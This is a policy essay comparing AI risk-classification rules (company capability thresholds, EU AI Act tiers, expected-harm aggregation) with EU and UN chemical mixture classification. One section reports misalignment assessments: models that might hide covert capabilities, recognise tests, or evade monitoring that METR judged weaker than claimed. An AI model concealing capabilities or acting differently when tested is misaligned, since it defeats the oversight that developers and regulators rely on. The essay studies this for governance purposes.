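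OpenAI's framework has three tiers for CBRN risks. A Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A Tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help once it is connected to laboratory equipment.

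OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. That policy leaves persuasion to other company rules. The newer framework covers harmful manipulation, as the EU Code requires, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand for risks such as influence operations. This is a fair point against applying a worst-case rule to every risk, since the damage from propaganda depends greatly on who spreads it and how widely.

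Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the companies' policies with the Code and lists version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Google defines "critical capability levels" for CBRN threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It sets alert thresholds below these levels, so a warning should come before a model reaches them.

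### When tests cannot rule a threshold out

Tests are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it has crossed one. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anybody make one, but a model that answers them all may still fail to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. OpenAI says that its routine tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, which leaves the company unsure whether they are dangerous.

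The cautious response is to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 (*System card*, 2025). The company could not rule out that the model would help with CBRN weapons, so it released the model under its "ASL-3" safeguards, which were stricter than those for earlier models. Google similarly released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra protections in August 2025, after the model reached the alert threshold for CBRN threats. According to its framework, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

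In a more recent case, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the top tier, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all its work as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, so the possible Critical classification delayed some work but did not prevent release.

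Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgment than it would like. As an additional precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company's measures do not show AI doubling the pace of development in a sustained way. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), recounts that in November the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, so the true figure could be on either side of 2. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that its newest model was still below the threshold.

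The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as its position. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has separated commitments it will keep regardless of what competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It only recommends that developers whose models reach certain capability thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. A company can therefore classify a model correctly without being bound to do everything it thinks the classification calls for.

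### The Claude decisions on biology

Anthropic's judgments on CB-2 show how much room a worst-case rule can leave for discretion. When it released Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided that the model had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, "with some uncertainty".

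Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic again placed the model at CB-1, not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. These weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

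An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the evidence relied heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers, on designing RNA sequences, was from May. If companies release a new model every few weeks, slow tests with human experts may not keep up.

In November Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by giving teams of experts 16 hours to use it on a difficult research task. Some worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on rare-earth elements. In passages Mowshowitz quotes from the company's report, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for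 feasibility, and the model often cited papers that were only loosely relevant or overestimated how novel an idea was. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the CB-2 threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it, which seems the right question. If a company doesn't say beforehand what score would put a model in the higher tier, it can explain each modest improvement as falling just short. In 2025, doubt was enough for Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also acknowledged doubt about whether the Mythos models reached CB-2, but still kept them below it. Its position on the Mythos models was stronger, because it judged with some uncertainty that they were below the threshold, whereas with Opus 4 it could not rule out that the threshold had been reached. The Mythos models also already had safeguards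 for CB-1. Still, Anthropic gave itself more benefit of the doubt at the higher threshold.

Fable and Mythos also show that one classification can lead to different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in those fields. The worst case determines what protection the model needs, and the intended use helps determine who gets the version with less protection.

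### Capability and actual harm

Critics object that being able to explain something dangerous is very different from causing harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) addressed part of this objection by testing whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

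Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, such as cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a good deal or hindered slightly.

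The trial is strong evidence against assuming that a model with a high score on biology questions can turn a beginner into a virologist. It is weaker evidence that capability doesn't matter, because so few people in either group finished that the study could have detected only a very large effect on completion. It also tested mid-2025 models on novices, whereas the CB-2 threshold concerns help for skilled teams. The time savings with Mythos 5.2 suggest that such teams benefit, although Anthropic's exercise had no comparison group and relied on estimates by participants and graders.

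Defenders of the worst-case rule can accept the trial's results and keep the rule if they measure how much a model adds to what people can do in a laboratory and give less weight to exam-style tests. This would make classification slower and more expensive, but it would avoid putting a model in the top tier merely because it scores well on biology questions.

Misclassification in that direction also does harm, because strict biology filters block students, doctors and vaccine researchers too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the blocks on the model's biology answers by about 85% to cut false alarms. The company continued to block work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. Evidently many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary even by its own standards. A worst-case rule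 should determine the strength of protection against the dangerous use, but it doesn't justify blocking all related work.

### What the tests may miss

A capability rule relies on tests, which can underestimate what a model can do. Testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out a skill, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives some of the reasoning behind the Act, also says that a model's full capabilities may become clear only after it is on the market.

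Tendencies are harder to test than skills. Two models may be equally able to sabotage a company's software, while only one is inclined to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. It claimed, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believed, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company thought.

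METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

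METR's criticism weakens any classification that relies on a company's assurance that its model is well behaved. It weakens classification by capability less, because METR agreed with Anthropic mainly on the grounds that the model's capabilities were limited. A model's hidden inclinations matter less as long as it can't do catastrophic damage. But this reassurance lasts only while tests can show that a dangerous capability is missing. After that, a regulator who can't verify the model's tendencies either can examine only the safeguards, and METR had doubts about those too.

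### Training compute and the ESM3 dispute

Training compute is an even rougher measure than a capability test, because it measures how much calculation went into training a model, not what the model learned to do. The biological model ESM3 has become a test case. It can complete a partial description of a protein's sequence, structure or function, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. It comes in three sizes, and anyone can download the smallest.

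*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* breaks a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. The authors based these judgments on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. The paper also cites researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger, partly because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory.

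ESM3 is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The paper gives a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 for the smallest version, but that appears to be the figure for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which can be downloaded, has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The lower figure is a bigger problem for classifying by compute, because the version with the fewest controls is also the furthest below the threshold.

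The threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations, but only if the model is general-purpose. The Commission's page describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a general-purpose model normally has to generate language as well as exceed 10^23 operations. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines list models of physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose. On this reading, the Commission can't consider whether ESM3 poses systemic risk.

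The paper suggests that the Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include a model with many uses within biology, designate ESM3, and revise its guidelines to match. The paper favors this combination because it needs no new law. It also suggests that legislators could let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. That would be slower, but it fits the worst-case rule better, because a model that can help design a pathogen is no safer for lacking unrelated abilities.

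## How chemical law classifies untested mixtures

A worst-case rule for AI depends on knowing what a system can do, which tests often leave uncertain. Chemical regulators have a similar problem with mixtures, and the Globally Harmonized System (GHS) provides detailed rules for classifying them when test data are missing.

The GHS replaced national rules under which the same liquid could count as flammable in one country but not in another. A UN conference called for a common system in 1992, and a UN committee adopted the first version ten years later. The UN revises it every two years. CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* dates the latest edition to September 2025.

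The EU applies the GHS through its 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). Manufacturers and importers classify most products themselves, much as AI providers do under the AI Act, although the EU sets binding classifications for some substances.

### Hazard first, use afterwards

Under the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), a company classifies a product by collecting data on its hazards, reviewing the data, and comparing the results with agreed criteria. Classification does not depend on exposure, so a solvent has the same classification in a car factory and in a school laboratory. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies the GHS to American workplaces. OSHA's *Appendix A to §1910.1200* warns that classifying a product as a carcinogen gives no information about how much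 cancer its use may cause.

Once a product has been classified, authorities may consider how it is used and how likely it is to cause harm when they decide what labels or other measures a setting needs. Workers who make a medicine may need a safety data sheet, which describes a chemical's hazards and the necessary precautions. A patient who takes the same medicine normally sees no GHS warning, because a doctor has prescribed the dose and a drug regulator has already accepted the risk.

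Chemical classification is therefore closer to the worst-case rule than to the intended-use rule, although the duties that follow may still depend on use.

The GHS also gives a product a separate result for each class of hazard, with no overall grade. It has 17 classes of physical hazard (such as flammable liquids), ten of health hazard and two of environmental hazard, most of them divided into categories. For acute toxicity, a product also gets a separate result for each route into the body. In an exercise from UNITAR's *Classifying mixtures in the GHS*, one mixture falls into category 2 for skin contact and category 4 for inhalation, but is not toxic enough to classify if swallowed. Its label would have the skull and crossbones, the symbol for the more severe result, and would warn that the mixture is fatal in contact with skin and harmful if inhaled.

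Countries can choose which classes and categories to adopt, but they should not move the boundaries between categories. If they adopt a category, they should also adopt all the more severe ones in that class. The EU, for example, uses the GHS's four most severe categories of acute toxicity but not the fifth.

### The order of evidence

For most health and environmental hazards, a company classifies a mixture from the best evidence available, in this order:

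1. test data on the mixture itself
2. test data on a similar mixture, if one of the six bridging principles applies
3. a calculation from the hazards and concentrations of the ingredients.

The GHS generally does not offer the third step for physical hazards. According to UNITAR's training material, a company without data on a mixture's physical hazards must test the complete mixture.

Companies use calculation most often, although it comes last in the order, according to Karjalainen's 2014 presentation for the European Chemicals Agency, *Mixtures classification*. Bridging suits only simple mixtures or simple changes to a mixture, and EU policy is to avoid new tests on animals. The pesticide Lithos CornProtect is a typical case. *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance 8‐methyldecan‐2‐yl propanoate* records that nobody tested the product for acute toxicity and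 that its classification for that hazard came from the calculation. The reviewers still noted a data gap for one ingredient, which made up more than 10% of the product, because they had too little information about the effects of repeated doses.

The order also limits a company's discretion. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), which revised CLP, clarifies that expert judgement can supplement the bridging principles but not replace them. If a company has several similar tested mixtures, it uses expert judgement to pick the most suitable. If bridging doesn't work, it has to use the calculation or another method the regulation specifies.

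### Adding up acute toxicity

Acute toxicity is the harm from a single dose, from several doses within a day, or from breathing something in for four hours. The usual measure for swallowed chemicals is the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals. An ingredient's acute toxicity estimate (ATE) is its LD50 if there is one, and otherwise a value derived from other data. A lower ATE means a more poisonous ingredient.

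| Oral category | ATE in mg/kg | Warning on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |

The GHS calculates the ATE of a mixture with this formula:

100 / ATE(mix) = Σ C(i) / ATE(i)

Here ATE(mix) is the estimate for the whole mixture, C(i) is the concentration of ingredient i in percent, and ATE(i) is the estimate for that ingredient. Σ means that the classifier calculates C(i) / ATE(i) for each relevant ingredient and adds the results. Harmless ingredients such as water and sugar add nothing to the sum.

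Suppose a mixture contains 20% of an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg, 30% of one with an ATE of 1,000 mg/kg, and 50% water.

20/100 + 30/1,000 = 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23

ATE(mix) = 100/0.23 ≈ 435 mg/kg

The mixture is in category 4, although its worst ingredient is in category 3 on its own. A rule that gave every mixture the category of its worst ingredient would overstate the hazard here, because the other four fifths of the mixture is less hazardous.

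In effect, the formula adds up fractions of a lethal dose. A dose of 435 mg/kg of the mixture contains 87 mg/kg of the first ingredient, which is 87% of that ingredient's ATE, and about 130 mg/kg of the second, which is 13% of its ATE. Together they make up one full dose. Adding the fractions makes sense only if part of a dose of one poison can replace part of a dose of another. *Comparative toxicity of plant protection products, their active substances and mixtures* explains that the method, known as concentration addition, assumes that the ingredients act on the body in a similar way. EU institutions widely accept it, partly because it needs less data than the main alternative and scientists consider it more cautious.

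If every ingredient has a measured ATE, the formula never rates a mixture as more toxic than its most toxic ingredient, because it computes a kind of average. But it gives strong poisons a lot of weight. If 1% of a mixture has an ATE of 0.5 mg/kg and the rest is water, the mixture's ATE is 100/(1/0.5) = 50 mg/kg, which puts it in category 2.

Under the general rule, companies count only ingredients that make up at least 1% of the mixture. But at 0.5%, the same poison would still bring the mixture to 100 mg/kg, which puts it in category 3. A company that applied the 1% rule mechanically would leave the poison out and classify the mixture as harmless. The GHS therefore tells companies to include smaller amounts if there is reason to think they matter, especially for ingredients in categories 1 and 2. Karjalainen's presentation gives a lower EU cut-off of 0.1% for ingredients in categories 1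 to 3.

Calculations for other hazards are simpler. For skin irritation, a company adds up the concentrations of the irritant ingredients, plus ten times the concentrations of the corrosive ones. In one of Karjalainen's examples, a mixture has 7% of an irritant and 0.5% of a strongly corrosive ingredient. The total is 7 + (10 × 0.5) = 12, above the limit of 10, so the mixture is classified as an irritant.

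The weights for harm to aquatic life can be much larger. In a UNITAR example, an ingredient that makes up only 0.5% of a mixture contributes 50 of the 59.5 points in the sum because it is extremely toxic to aquatic life. The limit is 25, so this ingredient alone would exceed it. A sum can still reflect a rare but severe component if the component's weight is large enough and the classifier knows that weight.

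### Ingredients with missing data

When a company knows an ingredient's category but not its ATE, it uses a standard value for the category, such as 5 mg/kg for category 2 and 500 mg/kg for category 4. Karjalainen gives the example of a mixture with 40% of a category 4 ingredient and 12% of a category 2 ingredient, whose measured LD50s are 400 and 30 mg/kg. The mixture has an ATE of 200 mg/kg (category 3) when calculated from the measured values, but about 40 mg/kg (category 2) when calculated from the standard ones.

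Most of the difference comes from the second ingredient, whose standard value is a sixth of the measured one. The standard value for the first ingredient is a little milder than the measured one, so substituting standard values isn't always cautious. Still, a company in this position has a reason to find the measured values, since they may lead to a milder label.

If even the category is unknown, an expert may be able to estimate the toxicity from similar substances, other tests or cases of human exposure. If that fails too, the method depends on how much of the mixture is unknown. Up to 10% in total, the company uses the ordinary formula and the unknown ingredients add nothing to the sum. Above 10%, it uses a corrected formula, where U is the total percentage of unknown ingredients:

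(100 − U) / ATE(mix) = Σ C(i) / ATE(i)

Suppose that the manufacturer of the mixture in the first example replaces 40 of its 50 percentage points of water with an ingredient of unknown toxicity. The known ingredients still add up to 0.23, but the calculation is now:

ATE(mix) = (100 − 40)/0.23 = 60/0.23 ≈ 261 mg/kg

The mixture moves from category 4 to category 3, and the symbol on its label changes from an exclamation mark to a skull and crossbones, even though nobody has shown that the new ingredient is poisonous.

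The correction is equivalent to assuming that the unknown part is as toxic as the average of the known part, including the remaining water. This is more cautious than ignoring the unknown part, but it is not a worst-case assumption. If the unknown ingredient had an ATE of 20 mg/kg, the mixture's correct ATE would be about 45 mg/kg, which is category 2.

The rule works less well at the 10% threshold. If the same ingredient made up exactly 10% of the mixture, the company would calculate 435 mg/kg and choose category 4, but the correct figure would be about 137 mg/kg, which is in category 3. The label and safety data sheet offer some protection, because they must state what percentage of the mixture has unknown acute toxicity whenever an ingredient without usable data makes up 1% or more, according to reachonline.eu's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic*, which reproduces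 the EU rules.

Gasiola and colleagues give an example of "risk hacking" in which an AI provider collects little data and so arrives at a risk of zero. The tactic would work less well under these rules. A chemical company can benefit from ignorance about a small part of its product, but it has to disclose the gap. Ignorance about a large part can lead to a stricter classification.

### When one ingredient classifies the whole mixture

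Chemical law sets a concentration limit for each ingredient that causes cancer, heritable genetic damage or harm to reproduction. If a single ingredient reaches its limit, the whole mixture takes on that ingredient's classification. The law does not add the concentrations of different ingredients together. Karjalainen's presentation gives the EU's general limits for carcinogens. Two reachonline.eu pages, both titled *Classification criteria for mixtures*, give the limits for mutagens and reproductive toxicants.

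| Hazard class | Limit for a category 1 ingredient | Limit for a category 2 ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.1% | 1% |
| Heritable genetic damage | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harm to reproduction | 0.3% | 3% |

A kilogram of paint containing one gram of a category 1 carcinogen is therefore classified as a category 1 carcinogen, even if the other 999 grams are harmless. American rules are stricter for category 2 carcinogens. OSHA requires the safety data sheet to include information about them when they make up at least 0.1% of the mixture, although a warning on the label is optional below 1%.

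This resembles the worst-case rule for AI but is less strict, because an ingredient below its limit normally has no effect on the classification. Karjalainen gives the example of a product that contains 1% of another mixture, which contains 1% of a carcinogenic impurity. The impurity makes up 0.01% of the final product, a tenth of the limit, so the product needs no cancer classification. The 2024 revision of CLP added this approach to the regulation so that companies do not have to over-classify such products.

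Not adding the concentrations of different carcinogens together also has a drawback. A mixture with ten different category 1 carcinogens at 0.09% each contains 0.9% carcinogens in total, nine times the limit for a single one, but it would not be classified as carcinogenic under the general limits.

A company can depart from the general limits, but the EU makes it easier to tighten them than to relax them. If adequate and reliable information shows that an ingredient is hazardous at a lower concentration, the company must set a lower limit. It may set a higher limit only in exceptional circumstances, when the information is adequate, reliable and conclusive. It can do neither for hazards on which the EU has already fixed a substance's classification. The GHS treats combined effects in a similar way. A company must consider any information that ingredients strengthen one another's effects,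 but it needs sufficient data to lower a classification because they weaken one another's effects.

### Why a clean test does not clear a carcinogen

For these hazards, the order of evidence also changes. Data on the ingredients come first, even if somebody has tested the complete mixture.

Karjalainen's later presentation, *CLP* (2023), explains that the reason is statistical. A lifetime cancer study typically uses 50 animals of each sex at each dose. That may be enough to detect the effect of a pure carcinogen, but probably not of a small amount of it in a mixture. If a test on the mixture shows no effect, the likely reason is that the test could not detect it.

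An animal test of a mixture can miss a carcinogen that makes up only a small part of it. Suppose that a certain dose of a pure carcinogen causes tumours in 20% of animals, and that the carcinogen makes up 1% of a mixture. If the effect falls in proportion to the amount, the same dose of the mixture causes tumours in 0.2% of animals. In a group of 100 animals, there is about an 82% chance that the carcinogen causes no tumours. Tumours that would have appeared anyway make a small effect even harder to detect. Researchers often can't solve this by giving the animals a hundred times as much of the mixture, because the other ingredients might poison them first.

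A positive result is much more informative, since it may reveal a hazard that the ingredient data did not show. The EU therefore treats positive and negative results differently. Under the revised Article 6(3) of CLP, companies must assess mixtures for cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction and hormone disruption using only data on the ingredients, unless an existing test on the mixture shows one of these hazards and the ingredient data did not. The company must then take that test into account as well. A negative result can't override what the company already knows about an ingredient's hazards.

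The GHS and the American rules are slightly more flexible. Both allow conclusive test data on the whole mixture to change its classification in individual cases, and neither explicitly limits the change to a stricter classification. But the test must be conclusive in its dose, duration, sensitivity and statistical analysis, which is hard to show when a study finds no harmful effect.

### Substances with several constituents

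Until recently, a company could sometimes avoid these rules because of how EU law distinguishes substances from mixtures. Some products, such as lavender oil, contain several chemicals but legally count as one substance. According to the 2024 revision, such a substance is toxicologically no different from a mixture.

Companies must now use the available data on each known constituent when they assess these substances for cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction and hormone disruption. Data on the whole substance count if they show one of these hazards or support the conclusions from the constituents. Whole-substance data that show no hazard, or a less severe one, do not override the data on the constituents.

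According to the European Parliament's *Revision of the rules on classification labelling and packaging of chemicals*, the Council wanted to remove the new provisions and have the Commission report on the subject within four years. The final law kept them but exempted substances that come from plants and have not been chemically modified, so the stricter rule does not apply to lavender oil for now. The stated reason is scientific evidence that some plant constituents are hazardous on their own but do not make the whole extract hazardous. The Commission must report on the exemption by 11 December 2029, and it can create other exemptions if evidence shows that the rules don't suit certain substances.

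The exemption is a concession to people who think a product can be safer than its parts suggest, but it covers only a group of substances for which there is some evidence. Companies whose products fall outside that group can't simply claim the same for them.

The new rules have applied since 1 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) postponed several labelling requirements from the same reform but kept this date, citing the need to protect health and the environment. Products already on the market before then have until 1 July 2028 to comply.

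### Why some harms add up and others do not

Chemical law adds up the hazards of a mixture's ingredients for some kinds of harm and goes by the worst ingredient for others. UNITAR's list of additive hazards includes acute toxicity, skin and eye damage, and harm to aquatic life. The non-additive hazards include cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction, allergies and most damage to particular organs.

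Regulators apply the worst-ingredient rule to skin allergies but the additive rule to fatal poisoning and permanent eye damage, so they don't reserve the worst-ingredient rule for the most severe harms.

A better explanation is that addition needs a common measure. Every acutely toxic ingredient has an acute toxicity estimate (ATE), so a classifier can express its contribution as a fraction of a dose. The categories for carcinogens provide no such measure, because they reflect the strength of the evidence. Category 1 is for substances known or presumed to cause cancer in humans and category 2 is for suspected ones, so combining two suspected carcinogens does not produce a known one. A strong carcinogen may even be in category 2 while a weak one is in category 1, if the evidence for the weak one is better.

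The law also sets a fixed limit for each ingredient because companies usually can't reliably measure how much cancer a mixture causes. With that measurement, a company could start with the mixture itself and would not need the limits.

Even for the additive hazards, classifiers add up only contributions to the same kind of harm, so they never combine a mixture's toxicity and its flammability into one score. An aggregation rule for an AI assistant would go further if it combined unfair rankings of job applicants and assistance with a biological weapon. Its weights would also differ. Chemical classifiers weight an ingredient by its concentration, which is a property of the product. The share of an assistant's conversations that are about biology depends on who uses it and could change next month without any change to the software.

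The concentration limits are much cruder than the toxicity formula. According to the GHS, some ingredients are hazardous below their general limit, and others are known to be safe at levels considerably above theirs. Karjalainen's claim that the system protects people adequately depends on the limits being cautious enough.

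## The case for combining the risks of all uses

An aggregation rule assigns an AI system a tier based on the combined harm of all its uses. Its supporters can point to gaps in both rival rules. The intended-use rule leaves out uses that the law doesn't list or the provider has excluded, even if people continue them. For example, Annex III of the AI Act doesn't mention ordinary health questions, yet a wrong answer about a drug dose can injure someone. The worst-case rule doesn't account for how rare a use is. It puts two assistants with the same knowledge of viruses in the same tier, even if one provider checks the identity of everyone who asks about viruses and the other lets anybody ask.

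The worst-case rule also gives providers little reason to fix smaller problems. If biological risk alone decides the tier, a provider that halves its system's errors in ranking job applicants stays in the same tier. Basing the tier on the total risk from all uses would make that improvement count toward the classification.

Small harms can also add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where a single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but users see many posts. Similarly, an assistant that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people could do more damage than one severe failure.

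Aggregation is also close to the Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI companies' safety policies for setting thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk.

### The assistant in numbers

The table illustrates the sum with invented numbers for the assistant that drafts text, answers health questions, ranks applicants and can discuss dangerous biology. A severity of 1 is a trivial harm, such as an embarrassing mistake in a letter, and a severity of 100 million is a catastrophe.

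| Use | Sessions per million | Probability of harm per session | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 899,990 | 0.00001 | 1 | about 9 |
| Health questions | 80,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 800 |
| Ranking applicants | 20,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous biology | 10 | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |

The total expected harm is about 2,809 points. Ranking applicants and dangerous biology contribute equally, although people use the system to rank applicants 2,000 times as often. If the provider had excluded every use except drafting, an intended-use rule would include only 9 points, about 0.3% of the total. A worst-case rule would include only biology and miss nearly two thirds of the expected harm.

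But the total depends heavily on the probability that a biology session leads to harm. If that probability is one in 100 million rather than one in a million, biology contributes 10 points and the total falls to 1,819. If it is one in 10,000, biology contributes 100,000 points and the total rises to 101,809. If the upper tier starts at 2,000, the first total is just below the limit and the second is about 50 times the limit. The formula for the acute toxicity of chemicals also gives a large weight to a small amount of strong poison, but toxicologists can usually measure how strong the poison is.

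### Expected risk, balancing and severity first

The calculation above gives the expected risk, which is one of Gasiola and colleagues' three readings. At the lowest estimate, it has what they call a "blind spot", because dangerous biology adds about as much to the total as drafting does.

Balancing brings in more than harm. The regulator considers four things:

- the expected risk without regulation
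- the benefits of the system's purpose
- how far regulation would reduce the risk
- what regulation would cost providers, deployers and the authorities.

It then picks the lowest tier that reduces the balanced risk to an acceptable level. Suppose the high-risk duties would halve the harm from ranking applicants, a gain of 500 points, and impose a burden equivalent to 200 points. They would be worthwhile for ranking but not for drafting, where they could gain at most 9 points. The purpose can also change the result. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues explain this as a different balance for a similar technology.

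A severity-first regulator with a severity threshold of 1,000 would estimate a probability only for dangerous biology. A probability-first regulator that examined only uses with more than a one in 10,000 chance of harm would examine health questions and ranking, but not dangerous biology. The order of the steps therefore determines which uses receive attention. Gasiola and colleagues see the severity-first order in the high-risk tier too, because Annex III lists uses with severe effects, and Article 6(3) can then remove a system from the tier if harm is improbable.

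### Building scenarios

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) propose classifying AI systems by their risk in realistic scenarios. They borrow their method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. A flood does more damage where people live on low ground and have no flood defences. They argue that the risk of an AI system similarly depends on the hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the existing responses that limit the harm.

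Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The hazards include outdated training data and a method that nobody can inspect. The software exposes defendants to unfair treatment and puts their right to a defence at risk. Defendants are more vulnerable if they are poor or if the judge doesn't understand the software's limits. One response might be a rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. These factors can make one another worse: biased data do more harm if the method is too opaque for anyone to notice the bias.

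The assessor rates the scenario's likelihood and severity on five levels each, then reads the risk tier from a grid of the two. The same software can be in different tiers in different courts. Novelli and colleagues write that scenarios "seem the only way" to classify general-purpose AI in detail and avoid treating all of it alike.

The lowest likelihood band in Novelli and colleagues' grid is much too wide, though. It covers every likelihood up to 20%, and even the most severe harm in that band gets only "limited" risk, the tier where the main duty is disclosure. A one in six chance of catastrophe would therefore get the same tier as a one in a billion chance. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative by Wisakanto and others that would separate the two, because its bands each span orders of magnitude. Novelli and colleagues' method also gives each scenario its own tier, and they don't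 explain how to get from many scenarios to one tier for a product like the assistant.

After the grid comes a test of proportionality, based on a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

Weight = (I × A) / (C × B)

I is how much the tier's duties interfere with the value the system serves, such as public safety, and A is the general importance of that value. C is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, such as the principle that courts punish people only for what they are guilty of, and B is that value's general importance. The assessor scores each as 1, 2, 4 or 16. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is proportionate. Above 4, the duties are too strict for what they protect, and below 1 they are too lax.

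For a ban on the crime-prediction software, they use I = 16 and set the other three values at 4:

(16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4

The ban barely passes. If an assessor lowered B by one step, from 4 to 2, the result would be 8 and the software would need a different tier. One lawyer's view of how much a legal principle matters could therefore decide whether a product is legal. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix the numerical value of fundamental rights in advance, and present the numbers as a way to make the trade-offs clear. They also admit that their detailed method could complicate procedures and deter investment at first. To limit this, they suggest that the EU specify the main risk factors for each area in Annex III.

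### Recent models of frontier AI risk

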